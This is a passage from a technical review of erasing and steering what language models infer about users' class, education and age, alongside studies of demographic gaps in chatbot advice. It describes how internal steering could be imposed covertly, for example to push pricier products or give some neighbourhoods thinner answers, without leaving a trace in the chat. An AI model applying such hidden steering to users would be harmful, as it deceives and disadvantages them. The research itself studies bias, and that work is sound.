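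The table applies this to the earlier proxies, job status and reading level, which correlate at 0.5 with education and 0.4 with each other. It assumes that the representation also has a separate coordinate for education itself, which the developer deletes in every case.

| Goal | Job status kept | Reading level kept | Education still predictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete only the education coordinate | 100% | 100% | 36% |
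| Independence among people with the same job status | 100% | 88% | 25% |
| Full independence | 75% | 75% | 0% |

A representation can be fully independent of education without being conditionally independent of it given income. The remainder of income is independent of education, but among people with the same income it reveals education exactly. In the bell-shaped example, a representation that met both standards would also have to be independent of income, so the developer has to choose between them.

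Choosing what to condition on is a value judgement. A developer who conditions on income accepts that a chatbot may treat richer and poorer users differently, and may therefore treat graduates and non-graduates differently on average. Conditioning on enough features can leave nearly all of the original association in place. The result is harder to check with exact incomes than with a few job categories, because few people share the same income.

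A third approach is to erase a named set of indicators together instead of trying to remove "class". In the next table, education, income and occupation again correlate at 0.4, and class is their sum. The last column is for an attribute the developer wants to keep, such as a user's knowledge of pensions, that also correlates at 0.4 with each indicator.

| Indicators erased | Variance of class still predictable | Pension knowledge kept |
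|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Education | 40% | 84% |
| Education and income | 14% | 77% |
| Education, income and occupation | 0% | 73% |

Erasing each further indicator removes less pension knowledge than erasing the one before, because the indicators overlap. A claim to have erased specific indicators is also easier to check than a claim to have erased "class", because an auditor can test whether three recorded indicators are predictable from a representation without first deciding how to measure class. Indicators outside the set, such as wealth, may remain predictable.

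### Removing class but keeping its constituents

A developer might want a chatbot to store a user's income, schooling and job but no information about their class. Good advice can depend on all three. But if class is the sum of these indicators, this is impossible, because the three together determine the user's class.

Requiring only linear guardedness doesn't help, because a coordinate's covariances with education, income and occupation must then add up to zero. If all three stayed unchanged, they would still add up to the original covariance with class. SPLINCE's assumptions therefore exclude erasing class while preserving all three. It could preserve the covariances with education and income, but the covariance with occupation would then have to cancel them. With correlations of 0.4, the education coordinate's covariance with occupation would change from 0.4 to −1.4, so the representation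 would associate more schooling with lower-status jobs.

An eraser could remove the sum and keep each indicator's difference from the person's average across the three. This would preserve 40% of each indicator's variance. The representation could still distinguish a poorly paid scholar from a rich builder who left school early, but not someone who ranks high on all three from someone who ranks low on all three. That goal is coherent, but achieving it would discard most of what the chatbot needs for financial advice.

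The result changes if class is a hidden social position that influences education, income and occupation. The same correlations of 0.4 fit a position that accounts for 40% of the variance of each indicator, so removing it would leave the other 60%. Erasing class while keeping all three indicators would no longer be contradictory by definition, but it would still fail because the indicators together would predict 67% of the variance of the position. The developer would also need labels for a position that nobody can observe directly.

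*LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, treats erasure as ill-defined for attributes such as gender and occupation because, unlike a medical symptom, they have no value that means "absent". By that reasoning, erasing class would have to produce a person without a class. But guardedness and independence require only that nobody can predict the attribute, so the edited representation describes someone whose class is unknown. The objection has more force when researchers interpret the change in a model's answers after erasure as the effect of the attribute, because they then need to specify what they are comparing against.

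A more useful goal for the developer is conditional independence. The chatbot could keep a user's stated income and use it for budgeting advice, while its representation held no further information about their schooling, occupation or family background. Class would still be partly predictable, but only from income. Two users with incomes of $25,000 who asked the same question would then get the same distribution of answers, even if their vocabulary suggested different classes.

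## Steering among several values of an attribute

When an attribute has only two values, steering can only move a user to the other value. With six levels of education, a developer can steer each user to any of five other levels, and some methods also need to know the user's starting level.

### Four steering formulas

In these formulas, *x* is a user's representation, *s* is the value it currently reflects, *t* is the target value and μ is a group's average representation.

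| Method | Edited representation |
|---|---|
| Adding a probe's weights | x + N · v_t |
| Matching means | x + (μ_t − μ_s) |
| Matching means and covariances | μ_t + A · (x − μ_s) |
| Decoding with another label | decoder(encoder(x), t) |

The simplest method is to add a probe's weights. Each value has its own probe and so its own vector, v_t. The strength *N* is not comparable across models. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández set it to 1 for Llama 3.1 8B, 2 for OLMo 2 7B and 200 for Gemma 2 9B, because Gemma's probe weights were about 100 times smaller than Llama's. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by setting the vector's length to a fraction of the representation's length.

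Adding the same steering vector for every user can't move them all to a value that lies between other values. Suppose users of lower, middle and upper socioeconomic status (SES) are represented at 0, 1 and 2 on a line. A lower-SES user has to move up to reach the middle and an upper-SES user has to move down, so no single vector can move both there.

Mean matching solves this problem by using a different shift for each starting value. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) proved that this is the smallest edit of its kind, by average squared distance, that stops linear probes from distinguishing the moved group from the target group. Six education levels give 30 pairs of start and target, but the developer only has to estimate six averages.

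The developer has to know each user's current level. To avoid this, the developer can apply LEACE, which gives every group the overall average, and then add the difference between the target group's average and the overall average. However, LEACE also deletes differences among people with the same education along the directions it removes. *MidSteer* (2026) derives a related formula for switching one concept to another while changing as little as possible outside the directions linked to the concept.

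Groups can also differ in spread. In an earlier example, users with low education were split between −1 and 1 on one coordinate and users with high education between −2 and 2. Both groups average 0, so matching means changes nothing. Singh and colleagues' second method, MiMiC, also matches covariances, which describe how widely the coordinates vary and how they vary together. With one coordinate, *A* is the target group's standard deviation divided by the starting group's. Here that is 2, which moves −1 to −2 and 1 to 2. With many coordinates, it is

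A = Σ_s^(−1/2) · (Σ_s^(1/2) · Σ_t · Σ_s^(1/2))^(1/2) · Σ_s^(−1/2)

where Σ is a group's covariance matrix. If both groups follow bell-shaped distributions, this turns one distribution into the other with the least movement. But a covariance matrix for 5,120 coordinates has about 13 million distinct entries, and the developer needs one for every value of the attribute. That is a lot to estimate for a small group, such as people with doctorates.

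### Steering with the conditional autoencoder

Simai and colleagues trained their autoencoder for erasure, but it can also steer. If the decoder receives the target label instead of the user's own, it produces a representation for the target value. In the four-cluster example, the code was the first coordinate. A lower-SES user at (1, 1) has the code 1, and decoding it with the upper-SES label gives (1, −1).

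Simai and colleagues prove that this conversion is exact if reconstruction is perfect, the code is independent of the attribute, and different kinds of user are not interchangeable. The four clusters break the last condition. Suppose users with a first coordinate of 1 are business travellers and those with −1 are holidaymakers. The second coordinate could serve as the code equally well, since it is also independent of SES and allows perfect reconstruction. With that code, the lower-SES business traveller at (1, 1) would become an upper-SES holidaymaker at (−1, 1). The training objective favors neither pairing when the clusters are equally common.

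Imperfect reconstruction is a more immediate problem. The researchers tried to make the language model Qwen2.5-7B less toxic by replacing its last internal state at every word. Perplexity, which measures how surprising the original model finds a text, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. It rose in much the same way when they encoded and decoded without changing the label, so the damage came from reconstruction errors. They therefore kept the original state and added only the difference that the label makes:

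x + β · [decoder(encoder(x), t) − decoder(encoder(x), s)]

At β = 1, this cut the average toxicity score of the model's text from 0.163 to 0.074, with a perplexity of 3.81. MiMiC reached a toxicity score of 0.078 and a perplexity of 3.94 when its continuations were about as similar to the prompts. All the steering tests on real data used two-valued concepts, toxicity and gender.

### What "neutral" could mean

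A developer may want the model to treat a user as having no particular class or education. With two groups, the midpoint between them is a natural choice for this neutral point, but with more groups there are several ways to define it. In the earlier education example, three equally common levels had averages of (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0).

| Meaning of "neutral" | Target |
|---|---|
| Halfway between the lowest and highest levels | (1, 0) |
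| The middle level | (1, 1) |
| The average user | (1, 1/3) |
| The average user, if half of users have high education and a quarter each of the others | (1.25, 0.25) |

The middle level of education is still a specific level, and the average depends on who uses the chatbot. An unordered attribute such as employment status has no middle level. Developers could also steer toward the model's representation of users who have revealed nothing, which they can find only by measuring it.

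An unedited model isn't necessarily an unbiased baseline. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, simulated users gave no demographic information and talked about ordinary things such as bread and movies. After six rounds, probes classified all of Gemma's users and about 90% of Llama's as children. The probes were trained on short introductions, so they may have misclassified the longer conversations.

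Steering everyone towards a neutral target also doesn't erase the attribute. Adding the same vector to two users' representations leaves the difference between them unchanged, along with anything that difference reveals about their class. Moving each group's average to the overall average, as LEACE does, achieves only linear guardedness.

### Thirty questions per attribute

Chen and colleagues tested whether steering a chatbot's representation of the user changes its answers. For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as "What car brands do you think are best for me?" for socioeconomic status. They generated two answers to each question, steering the representation to opposite extremes of the attribute. To steer it, they added the probe's weights at layers 20 to 29 with a strength of 8, settings they had chosen using a few other questions. They applied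 this edit to the last token each time the model generated a new one.

GPT-4 then saw both answers and had to pick the one better suited to a given group, so guessing would succeed half the time.

| Attribute | Values compared | Success, control probes | Success, reading probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Adolescent and older adult | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Education | Some schooling and college or beyond | 1.00 | 0.87 |
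| SES | Low and high | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The control probes steered better, although they were slightly less accurate at reading the attributes. Chen and colleagues suggest that moving far along a reading probe's direction produces representations unlike any the model normally computes. When steered toward high SES, the chatbot recommended luxury cars with either probe, but only the control probe changed its usual greeting, to "Good day to you, sir/madam!"

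These results are good evidence that the chatbot uses the directions the probes found, which probe accuracy alone could not establish. They are less informative about how precise the control is. Thirty successes out of 30 are compatible with a true success rate of about 90%. The judge only compared answers steered toward opposite values, so one of the two could have been no different from an unsteered answer. The test also never steered the chatbot to middle SES, a high school education or adulthood, the intermediate values that distinguish a multi-valued attribute from a two-valued one.

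Some of the changes were harmful. After steering to low SES, the chatbot told a user in Los Angeles that there were no direct flights to Hawaii, which was false. Recommending the cheapest flight would have been a reasonable adjustment to a tight budget. When asked for three car brands, the chatbot named Mercedes-Benz, BMW and Audi for a high-SES user but gave a low-SES user only general advice on choosing a car. In a separate study with 19 participants, one person asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, then set the SES control towards low and received an eight-day itinerary instead.

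### Steering to values in between

Chen and colleagues found that as they steered the chatbot more strongly towards high SES, it suggested more expensive cars and New York apartments. This shows that stronger steering has a larger effect, but not that some weaker push towards high or low SES would correspond to middle SES.

If the representations lie on a curve, a weaker push can miss the values in between. In the earlier example, people aged 25, 45 and 65 were at (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Moving a 25-year-old halfway to 65 in a straight line gives (0, 0), where nobody is, instead of the 45-year-olds' (0, 1). Steering along the curve would pass through (0, 1). This method worked in Wurgaft and colleagues' experiment with sums about people's ages.

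Steering can also match whole distributions instead of applying a fixed linear shift. *DiMaS* (2026) took this approach with models that control robots from images and instructions, and found that a fixed linear shift was inadequate for steering features of the robots' behaviour. It is an open question whether a fixed shift is also inadequate for a chatbot's representation of its user, and the answer may differ between age, which is continuous, and education, which has a few named levels.

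### Correcting stereotyped guesses

*Reading Between the Prompts* provides the best available test of intermediate targets. Its purpose was to stop models from overriding what users say about themselves. A simulated user said, for example, that they were an adult, then spent six rounds asking about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits stereotypically associated with teenagers. The researchers then steered the model towards the user's stated group. They used four age groups (children, teenagers, adults and older adults) but dropped the middle SES group, leaving only high and low.

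One measure of success was which group the model gave the highest probability after the words "I think the age of this user is". The other was how often the model's answers mentioned the right group and no other. The questions for this second measure included indirect ones such as "How much sleep should I get at my age?"

Steering worked very well on the first measure. For age, the steered model ranked the stated group first in at least 92% of conversations in 35 of the 36 combinations of model, stated group and stereotyped group. The exception was Gemma with adults who had discussed teenagers' interests, where steering raised the share from 54% to 72%. For SES, the share was 100% in every combination.

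The results for actual answers were less consistent:

- In OLMo, correct mentions of the user's age group in answers to indirect questions rose by 10 to 23 percentage points in every combination.
- In Llama, they rose by 7 to 9 points for children and older adults and by 1 to 6 points for adults, but fell by 7 to 8 points for teenagers.
- In Gemma, they rose for most groups but hardly changed for teenagers.

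Steering towards a value in the middle of the scale can therefore backfire even when the model's ranking of the groups looks perfect. There is less evidence on class, because the models rarely mentioned socioeconomic status when answering indirect questions, with or without steering. The count included only explicit mentions of the group, so it missed hints such as Llama's offers of "budget-friendly" options.

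Mentioning the user's group is also an imperfect sign of a good answer. As the researchers increased the steering strength in Gemma, its answers mentioned the group more and more until they broke down into repetition.

The researchers also tried steering towards a neutral "no information" class when users had not stated a group, hoping to cancel out the stereotypes. For some attributes, the model became less likely to rank the stereotyped group first, but its answers to indirect questions generally mentioned that group more often. One possible reason is that the "no information" probe had learned to separate greetings like "Hello" from introductions like "Hello, I'm a teenager". The direction between those two may have little to do with the clues in a conversation about food or hobbies. Steering can help a model respect what users say about themselves, but it did not stop the models from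 guessing a group when users had not stated one.

### Side effects on correlated attributes

Adding *N* times the steering vector *v* for education changes an income probe's score by *N* times the dot product of *v* and the probe's weights *w*, so the score changes unless *v* and *w* are at right angles. Using the difference between group averages as the steering vector has the same problem, because graduates differ from other people in more than education.

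In the earlier example of 100 people, 30% of the 50 with low education had high incomes, compared with 70% of the 50 with high education. Suppose a representation has one coordinate for education and one for income, each 0 for low and 1 for high. The average is (0, 0.3) for the low-education group and (1, 0.7) for the high-education group, so steering from low to high education by matching the group means also adds 0.4 to everyone's income coordinate.

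| Method | Income coordinate, low-income user | Income coordinate, high-income user |
|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 0 | 1 |
| Matching means | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Matching means among people with the same income | 0 | 1 |
| Ideal autoencoder | 1 | 0 |

The autoencoder's objective explains why it switches income along with education. The only code that is independent of education and still allows perfect reconstruction records whether a person's income is common or rare for their education. Low income is common among people with low education and high income among people with high education, so converting a person from one education level to the other also switches their income. The theorem that guarantees exact conversion assumes that everything else is independent of the attribute, but here income depends on education.

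Real representations are more complicated, and a trained autoencoder won't necessarily perform this badly. But in the four-group simulation described earlier, a probe for the target group classified every conversion as successful at every level of correlation, even as the conversions became less accurate, so checking only whether steering reached its target would have missed the problem.

Whether steering should also change income depends on the attribute. Steering class may have to change it, because income is part of class. For education, a developer could reasonably want either to give the user a degree while keeping their income the same, or to make them a typical graduate, who earns more. Matching means among people with the same income suits the first goal, and ordinary mean matching comes closer to the second.

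Chen and colleagues list as a limitation their assumption that the chatbot represents the attributes independently, and their examples suggest that it may not. When they steered the chatbot to "some schooling" and asked about molecular biology, it used emojis and compared DNA and a new cell to a "big kid" and a "little kid". It used toys to explain supply and demand. These read like answers for a child rather than an adult who left school early. Chen and colleagues had defined "some schooling" as elementary school, middle school or anything else before high school, so many of the imaginary users in that group may have been children. If so, the steering vector could have encoded age as well as education.

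A single success rate isn't enough to detect such effects. An auditor could steer the same users to each of Chen and colleagues' ten values of age, education and SES in turn. After each edit, the auditor would apply probes for the other two attributes at a later layer, because an edit that changes only education might still lead later layers to represent a higher income. A judge who didn't know the target would also rate how old, educated and wealthy the user seemed from each answer. Adding random vectors of the same length would show how much any disturbance of that size changes the ratings. The auditor would have to train the probes on data in which the attributes vary separately, because a probe for income trained on typical users might partly detect education.

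The closest published measurements concern gender and profession. Simai and colleagues steered representations of women's biographies towards "male" and checked whether a fixed classifier, trained on unedited biographies, could still predict the profession.

| Language model | Unedited | Matching means | Matching means and covariances | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 80.5% | 78.2% | 74.0% | 78.2% |
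| DeepSeek | 84.8% | 84.2% | 78.1% | 83.7% |
| LLaMA | 83.4% | 82.3% | 77.1% | 81.8% |

All three methods changed the predicted gender more than 99% of the time, but matching covariances lowered accuracy on profession by 6 to 7 points, while the others lowered it by at most about 2. Matching the target group more completely can evidently do more damage to other attributes. These figures don't show which professions the classifier wrongly predicted more often. If it more often mistook nurses for surgeons after the edit, for instance, steering gender would also have shifted occupational status.

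Steering can also obscure what is particular to a user. Jeong and colleagues wanted language models that simulate users in chatbot tests to behave more like real people. They found a direction that separates the user role from the assistant role, and steering Qwen 3.5 9B along it made the model's messages shorter and more casual, like those of real users. But in simulated maths lessons, steering exaggerated the behaviour the model had been told to show by an average of 17.9 percentage points relative to real users, and the researchers warn that it may obscure individual profiles. Being a user is a role, not a demographic attribute, but steering a chatbot towards "low SES" could similarly replace a particular person with a caricature of the group.

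### Imposing a value on a user

Chen and colleagues built their steering method into a dashboard that displays the chatbot's inferences about the user and lets the user change them. Participants rated their wish to use this control at 6.0 out of 7 on average. The dashboard also let them discover unequal treatment. One woman got better answers after she set her gender to male, and said it made her sad that the better setting didn't match her profile.

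The same edit works without the user's knowledge or consent. A shop could set every customer's representation to high SES so that its chatbot recommends more expensive products, as the edit did for cars and apartments. A company could set people from certain neighbourhoods to low SES or little schooling, which would give them shorter or less complete answers. In their ethics statement, Simai and colleagues acknowledge the general risk that a decoder for removing a concept can also steer towards it.

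Steering is harder to notice than an instruction in the prompt because it leaves the chat history unchanged. Chen and colleagues present this as a privacy advantage, but it also means that a user or auditor who reads the full conversation would find no trace of an imposed value. The Hawaii answer would look like an ordinary mistake about flights. An outside auditor could look for a pattern by sending the same questions from many accounts and comparing the answers, but would need access to the model's internal computations to attribute the pattern to steering.

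## Proxies in what users write and their effect on answers

A chatbot can treat two groups differently without representing which group anyone belongs to, if it responds to something that differs between them, such as what they tend to talk about. Erasing the attribute itself might then do little to make the answers more equal.

### How people of different classes use chatbots

In *The AI Gap*, Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025) surveyed 1,000 crowdworkers in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants placed themselves on a ten-rung social ladder. The researchers counted rungs 1 to 3 as lower class, 4 to 7 as middle class and 8 to 10 as upper class. They also asked participants to copy in their latest requests to chatbots, which yielded 6,482 requests.

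Participants of all classes asked about translation, mental health and medical problems. Only the upper class had distinct clusters of requests about travel destinations, inclusivity and communication at work. Other subjects came up in every class but in different forms. On money, lower-class participants asked how to reduce their debt or where in the US it was cheapest to live, while upper-class participants asked about cryptocurrency trends and when to buy a house. On work, lower-class participants wanted jobs that needed no experience or degree, and upper-class participants wanted advice on managing a team.

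Differences in style were smaller:

| | Lower | Middle | Upper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average words per request | 27.0 | 22.3 | 18.4 |
| Concreteness of the words (1 = abstract, 5 = concrete) | 2.66 | 2.63 | 2.57 |
| Requests with greetings or polite phrases | 6.3% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| Requests with jargon | 3.3% | 4.2% | 4.9% |

Upper-class participants wrote significantly shorter requests than lower-class ones and used significantly more abstract words than either of the other classes. The differences in politeness and jargon were not statistically significant, although the paper's abstract lists "hello" and "thank you" among the signs of lower status.

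A simple classifier that counted words scored 39 out of 100 at identifying the writer's class, on a measure that gives the three classes equal weight. Always guessing the largest class scores 25, and guessing randomly in proportion to the size of each class scores about 33. The wording of these requests therefore indicates class only weakly, whereas word counts identified status 96% of the time in the synthetic conversations described earlier. A long conversation would presumably reveal more about class than a single request does. The survey also relied on participants' own view of their status, and some may have invented requests or had a chatbot write them.

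### Advice that follows a real conversation

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) tested whether such differences affect advice. They used PRISM, a collection of 8,011 conversations between people and chatbots that records each person's age, education and other attributes. They added a question to the end of each conversation and gave the whole text to two open models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B. The questions covered medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, political facts and starting salaries. Each question included the relevant details, so the answer shouldn't have depended on who was asking.

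A significance test on each question compared the answers given to a group with those given to a reference group. Chance alone would produce a significant difference on about 5% of questions. In some subject areas, the models' answers differed significantly between Black and white users, or between women and men, on more than half of the questions, and some age groups showed differences on a similar scale. The models were less likely to advise older users to see a doctor about the same symptoms, and recommended lower starting salaries to them for the same job.

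These percentages measure how often answers differed, not by how much. Kearney and colleagues measured the probability of "yes" and "no", so they could detect shifts too small to change the answer. For the medical and legal topics, they chose the questions on which each model was least certain. The largest average salary difference between groups was just over $400. Their estimates for education adjust for gender and ethnicity but not for age, so they may partly reflect differences between generations.

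*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* repeated the experiment in 2026 to measure the size of the differences and find their cause. It added 26,521 conversations from the Community Alignment Dataset, whose participants lived in India and the United States. It tested three other open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B, on 50 questions from each of the five subject areas. Neither dataset includes income or a measure of class, so education and employment status are the closest available measures.

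Where salary advice differed significantly between groups, the two groups furthest apart differed by $342 on average and by $883 at most. For the yes-or-no questions, the average gap ranged from 0.7 percentage points on legal questions to 2.2 on benefits, with a maximum of 4.9. Differences were largest for region and ethnicity, and among the smallest for education.

Individual conversations led to much bigger differences, up to $20,000 in recommended salary. But it is misleading to set that figure beside $342, because it is the most extreme difference among thousands of conversations, while $342 is a gap between averages. The study also offers a fairer comparison, the typical difference between the salaries that Gemma recommended to two PRISM users:

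| | Same demographic group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Topic affected salaries more than group did. Discussing the same topic brought two users' salaries $173 to $194 closer together, while belonging to the same group brought them at most $25 closer. Two users who shared both still received salaries almost $1,500 apart, so most of the variation came from other features of the conversations or from differences within a topic. The PRISM topics are broad, with only 22 clusters covering 70% of the conversations.

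The two studies also have conflicting results on age. Kearney and colleagues found lower salary recommendations for older users, while the 2026 study found slightly lower ones for younger users. Both used PRISM and the same questions, so the direction of the gap probably depends on the model.

### How well the models could identify users

Models could produce these gaps by inferring who the user is. To test this, the 2026 study asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger open model, to guess the attributes of PRISM users from their conversations. The table shows the percentage of correct guesses for four of the seven attributes.

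| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Always guessing the most common group | Guessing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age (three groups) | 50.5 | 52.8 | 33.3 |
| Education (three levels) | 33.0 | 59.7 | 33.3 |
| Gender (three groups) | 58.6 | 49.8 | 33.3 |
| English proficiency (two levels) | 70.4 | 58.9 | 50.0 |

Kimi predicted education no better than chance and never predicted that anyone was 55 or older. The researchers turned off its reasoning mode and asked for all seven attributes at once, which may have hurt its performance.

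They also trained linear probes on the representations of Llama and Gemma. The best probes scored only about 40 out of 100 when they had to distinguish all the groups. With two groups of equal size, where chance is about 50, the best scored about 70, even though some pairs should have been easy to separate, such as people aged 18 to 24 and people over 55. The probes used only the last position in each conversation and may have missed information elsewhere, but the gap between them and the nearly perfect probes on synthetic conversations is still large.

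Even weak inference of demographic attributes could cause the gaps, because the gaps are small too. A model that guessed age only slightly better than chance and adjusted its advice to match would produce a small average difference. Comparing demographic attributes with other possible causes gives stronger evidence.

### Topics that predict advice

To make this comparison, the researchers fitted regressions that predicted a model's average advice after each conversation. The predictors were the user's demographic attributes, the topic, and many features of the writing, including emotion, politeness, readability and length. Topics were usually the strongest predictors. For Llama's salary advice in the Community Alignment Dataset, the full regression explained 78% of the variation.

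Conversations about luxury travel led the models to recommend higher salaries, while those about tight budgets or job searches led them to recommend lower ones. Luxury topics also made the models less likely to tell users they were eligible for benefits, and job searches made them more likely to.

A model that took luxury travel as a sign of wealth would behave this way. The datasets don't record wealth or class, so the regressions couldn't test this explanation, and the strong effect of topic doesn't rule out that the models infer class. Other effects are harder to explain this way. People who had discussed pets were more likely to be advised to see a doctor. Requests for creative writing led Qwen to give legal answers that favoured the user, but some of these requests had the opposite effect in Gemma.

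When people choose topics freely, their choices can differ by demographic group. In PRISM, younger users were more likely to discuss job searches, more educated users travel, and users whose education ended with secondary school pets. A model that reacts only to these topics will therefore give somewhat different advice to different age and education groups.

The researchers estimated how much of the demographic influence is explained by topics by fitting the regressions with and without topics. For each of the 30 combinations of dataset, model and subject area, they calculated the median change in the weight on demographic attributes. Across these combinations, the median reduction from adding topics averaged 15%, so most of the demographic influence remained.

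Even that 15% is hard to interpret. The average reduction was about 9% in PRISM, where users chose what to discuss, and about 21% in the Community Alignment Dataset, where the organisers assigned most of the opening prompts at random. If topics were proxies for groups, the reduction should be larger where people choose their own topics. PRISM's broad topic categories may have hidden some of the effect. Part of the reduction may also come from the regression method, which penalises large weights. Adding hundreds of strong topic predictors can therefore shrink the weights of other predictors, even those unrelated to topic.

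### What erasure would do to a topic effect

If the disparity comes through topics, the effect of erasure depends on how the developer does it. Suppose half of younger users and a fifth of older users have discussed a job search, and the two age groups are the same size. A chatbot recommends a salary of $79,000 to users who have discussed a job search and $80,000 to everyone else. It does not use age, but its recommendations average $79,500 for younger users and $79,800 for older ones.

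The table compares three edits under the assumptions that one coordinate of the representation records whether the user discussed a job search and that the recommendation depends only on that coordinate.

| Edit | Younger, job search | Younger, other topic | Older, job search | Older, other topic | Gap between averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $79,000 | $80,000 | $79,000 | $80,000 | $300 |
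| Delete a separate age coordinate | $79,000 | $80,000 | $79,000 | $80,000 | $300 |
| LEACE, with a separate age coordinate | $79,150 | $80,150 | $78,850 | $79,850 | $0 |
| LEACE, with no other clue to age | $79,650 | $79,650 | $79,650 | $79,650 | $0 |

Deleting the age coordinate changes nothing because the chatbot wasn't using it. An eraser fitted to statements such as "I am 70 years old", or to conversations on assigned topics, could fail in the same way. In that data, topic has little or no relation to age, so the eraser isn't fitted to remove topic information.

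LEACE removes the gap if the developer fits it to real conversations with known ages, because it equalises the average of every coordinate across ages, including the topic coordinate, which represents job searches. If the representation also contains age, LEACE uses age to adjust the topic coordinate, so older job-seekers get $300 less than younger ones who had the same conversation. If the topic is the only clue to age, LEACE deletes the topic. Everyone then gets the same advice, but the chatbot loses the information that a user is looking for work.

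This example is hypothetical, as the 2026 study did not test erasure. Its regressions show which features of a conversation predict advice, not which parts of the representation the models use. A direct test would be to fit one eraser to age or education and another to topic, then measure how much of the gap remained after each. The study's results might also differ in ordinary use, since it placed unrelated questions after existing conversations and required answers of a single word or number.

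### When the signs of class are explicit

Models can react differently to a user's background when it is stated outright than when it is implied. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of signalling race and gender, including names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels, and measured how each changed a model's answers from those it gave without any signal. The changes for Black and white users correlated at about 0.98 when the kind of signal was the same, while the changes for a single group correlated at only about 0.66 across different kinds of signal. The difference between Black and white users was larger with explicit labels than with earlier conversations. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) likewise found stronger bias with highly explicit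 signals than with subtler ones. Neither result concerns class, but both suggest that an eraser fitted to explicit statements may not remove what a model picks up from ordinary conversation.

For class, the kind of signal can change which group a model favours. In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) had four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters act as admissions officers and decide whether to admit fictional applicants to 60 US colleges. The researchers created 30,000 applicants, using published statistics to make grades, test scores and activities depend realistically on family income.

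The models strongly favoured applicants with direct signs of disadvantage. When the prompt gave only a college's general level of selectivity, qualifying for a fee waiver multiplied an otherwise similar applicant's odds of admission by 1.9 to 5.9. The models also favoured applicants whose parents had not attended college. When the signs were indirect, the models slightly favoured more advantaged applicants. Each step up in neighbourhood income, which was divided into five bands, raised the odds of admission by 3% to 8%, and attending a private school gave a slight advantage.

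An eraser that removed only fee waivers and parental education would therefore take away the advantage for poorer applicants and leave the small advantage for applicants from richer neighbourhoods. Erasing all signs of class would make the models' decisions depend less on class, but poorer applicants would lose an advantage that some colleges intend to give them.

When Nghiem and colleagues also asked for a short justification, fee waivers and parental education generally had less effect on decisions, but in the same direction. Parental education appeared in 67% of the justifications and fee waivers in 44%, but neighbourhood in only 5%. Someone who checked for class bias by reading the justifications would probably miss the effect of neighbourhood.

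Newer models showed the opposite bias in a different task. Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, asked six models to act as school counsellors and rate students on four-point scales. When a description contained little more than a label, the models rated the career prospects of a "low-income" student 0.59 points lower than those of "a student", and those of an affluent student 0.39 points higher.

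The purpose of the judgement may explain the difference. Admissions officers may treat hardship as a reason to admit someone, whereas counsellors predict what a student is likely to achieve, which invites stereotypes. The average effect of socioeconomic labels in the counselling study fell from 0.31 points with minimal descriptions to 0.08 when the models also saw average grades and attendance. GPT-5.2 had the least bias overall, and Grok 4.1 Fast had the largest gap between rich and poor students.

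A user's stated background may also affect how accurately a model answers. MIT News reports that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 sometimes gave less accurate answers to the users who could benefit most from them. In the experiment, summarised in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, the models received short biographies giving users' education, English proficiency and country of origin. These models are old, so current ones may behave differently.

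### Asking the model to be fair

The simplest remedy is to tell a model not to let a user's characteristics affect its advice. The 2026 study tested this on Llama and Qwen, using PRISM conversations and the three subject areas with the largest group differences. It added an instruction to consider possible biases from "inferred or stated user characteristics" and to give fair advice.

| Subject | Significant differences, before and after | Average gap, before and after |
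|---|---|---|
| Political facts | 16 → 9 | 0.72 → 0.60 points |
| Benefits | 15 → 14 | 2.16 → 2.42 points |
| Salary | 18 → 18 | $334 → $336 |

The instruction helped only with political questions, where it reduced the average gap by just a sixth. This would be expected if the gaps come from topics, because a model could follow the instruction and still answer differently after a conversation about luxury travel. It could also mean that a general request for fairness is too vague. Telling the model to ignore the earlier conversation would help distinguish the two explanations.

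A developer could also leave out the earlier conversation. A chatbot could answer the salary questions without it, because they already gave the job, location, education and experience. This would remove any effect of earlier topics, but the wording of the question could still reveal something about the user. It also wouldn't work for requests that depend on earlier messages, such as shortening a cover letter.

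Developers can also train models to refuse to judge people by class. In *SocioEval*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to choose between people of different classes, for example for a job in which first impressions mattered. The share of biased answers ranged from 0.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 34% for Mistral Small, and Anthropic's models refused most often. Refusal works when a request openly asks for a judgment based on class, but it does little to protect a user who asks about a salary without mentioning class.

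### Erasing what self-descriptions reveal

Most erasure methods must be fitted to data labeled with each person's attributes, and companies often don't have these labels. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces H-SAL, an adaptation of the linear erasure method SAL, mentioned earlier, that uses people's descriptions of themselves instead.

1. Convert each person's text and self-description into two vectors, *x* and *h*.
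2. Calculate the covariance between every number in *x* and every number in *h*.
3. Find the directions in *x* that covary most strongly with the self-descriptions, and delete the top *k* of them.

In symbols, if the columns of *U* are those *k* directions, the edited representation is

x̂ = (I − U Uᵀ) x

The developer needs self-descriptions only to fit the eraser, as with the labels for LEACE. A single edit covers everything the self-descriptions reveal, so the developer doesn't need to list the attributes in advance.

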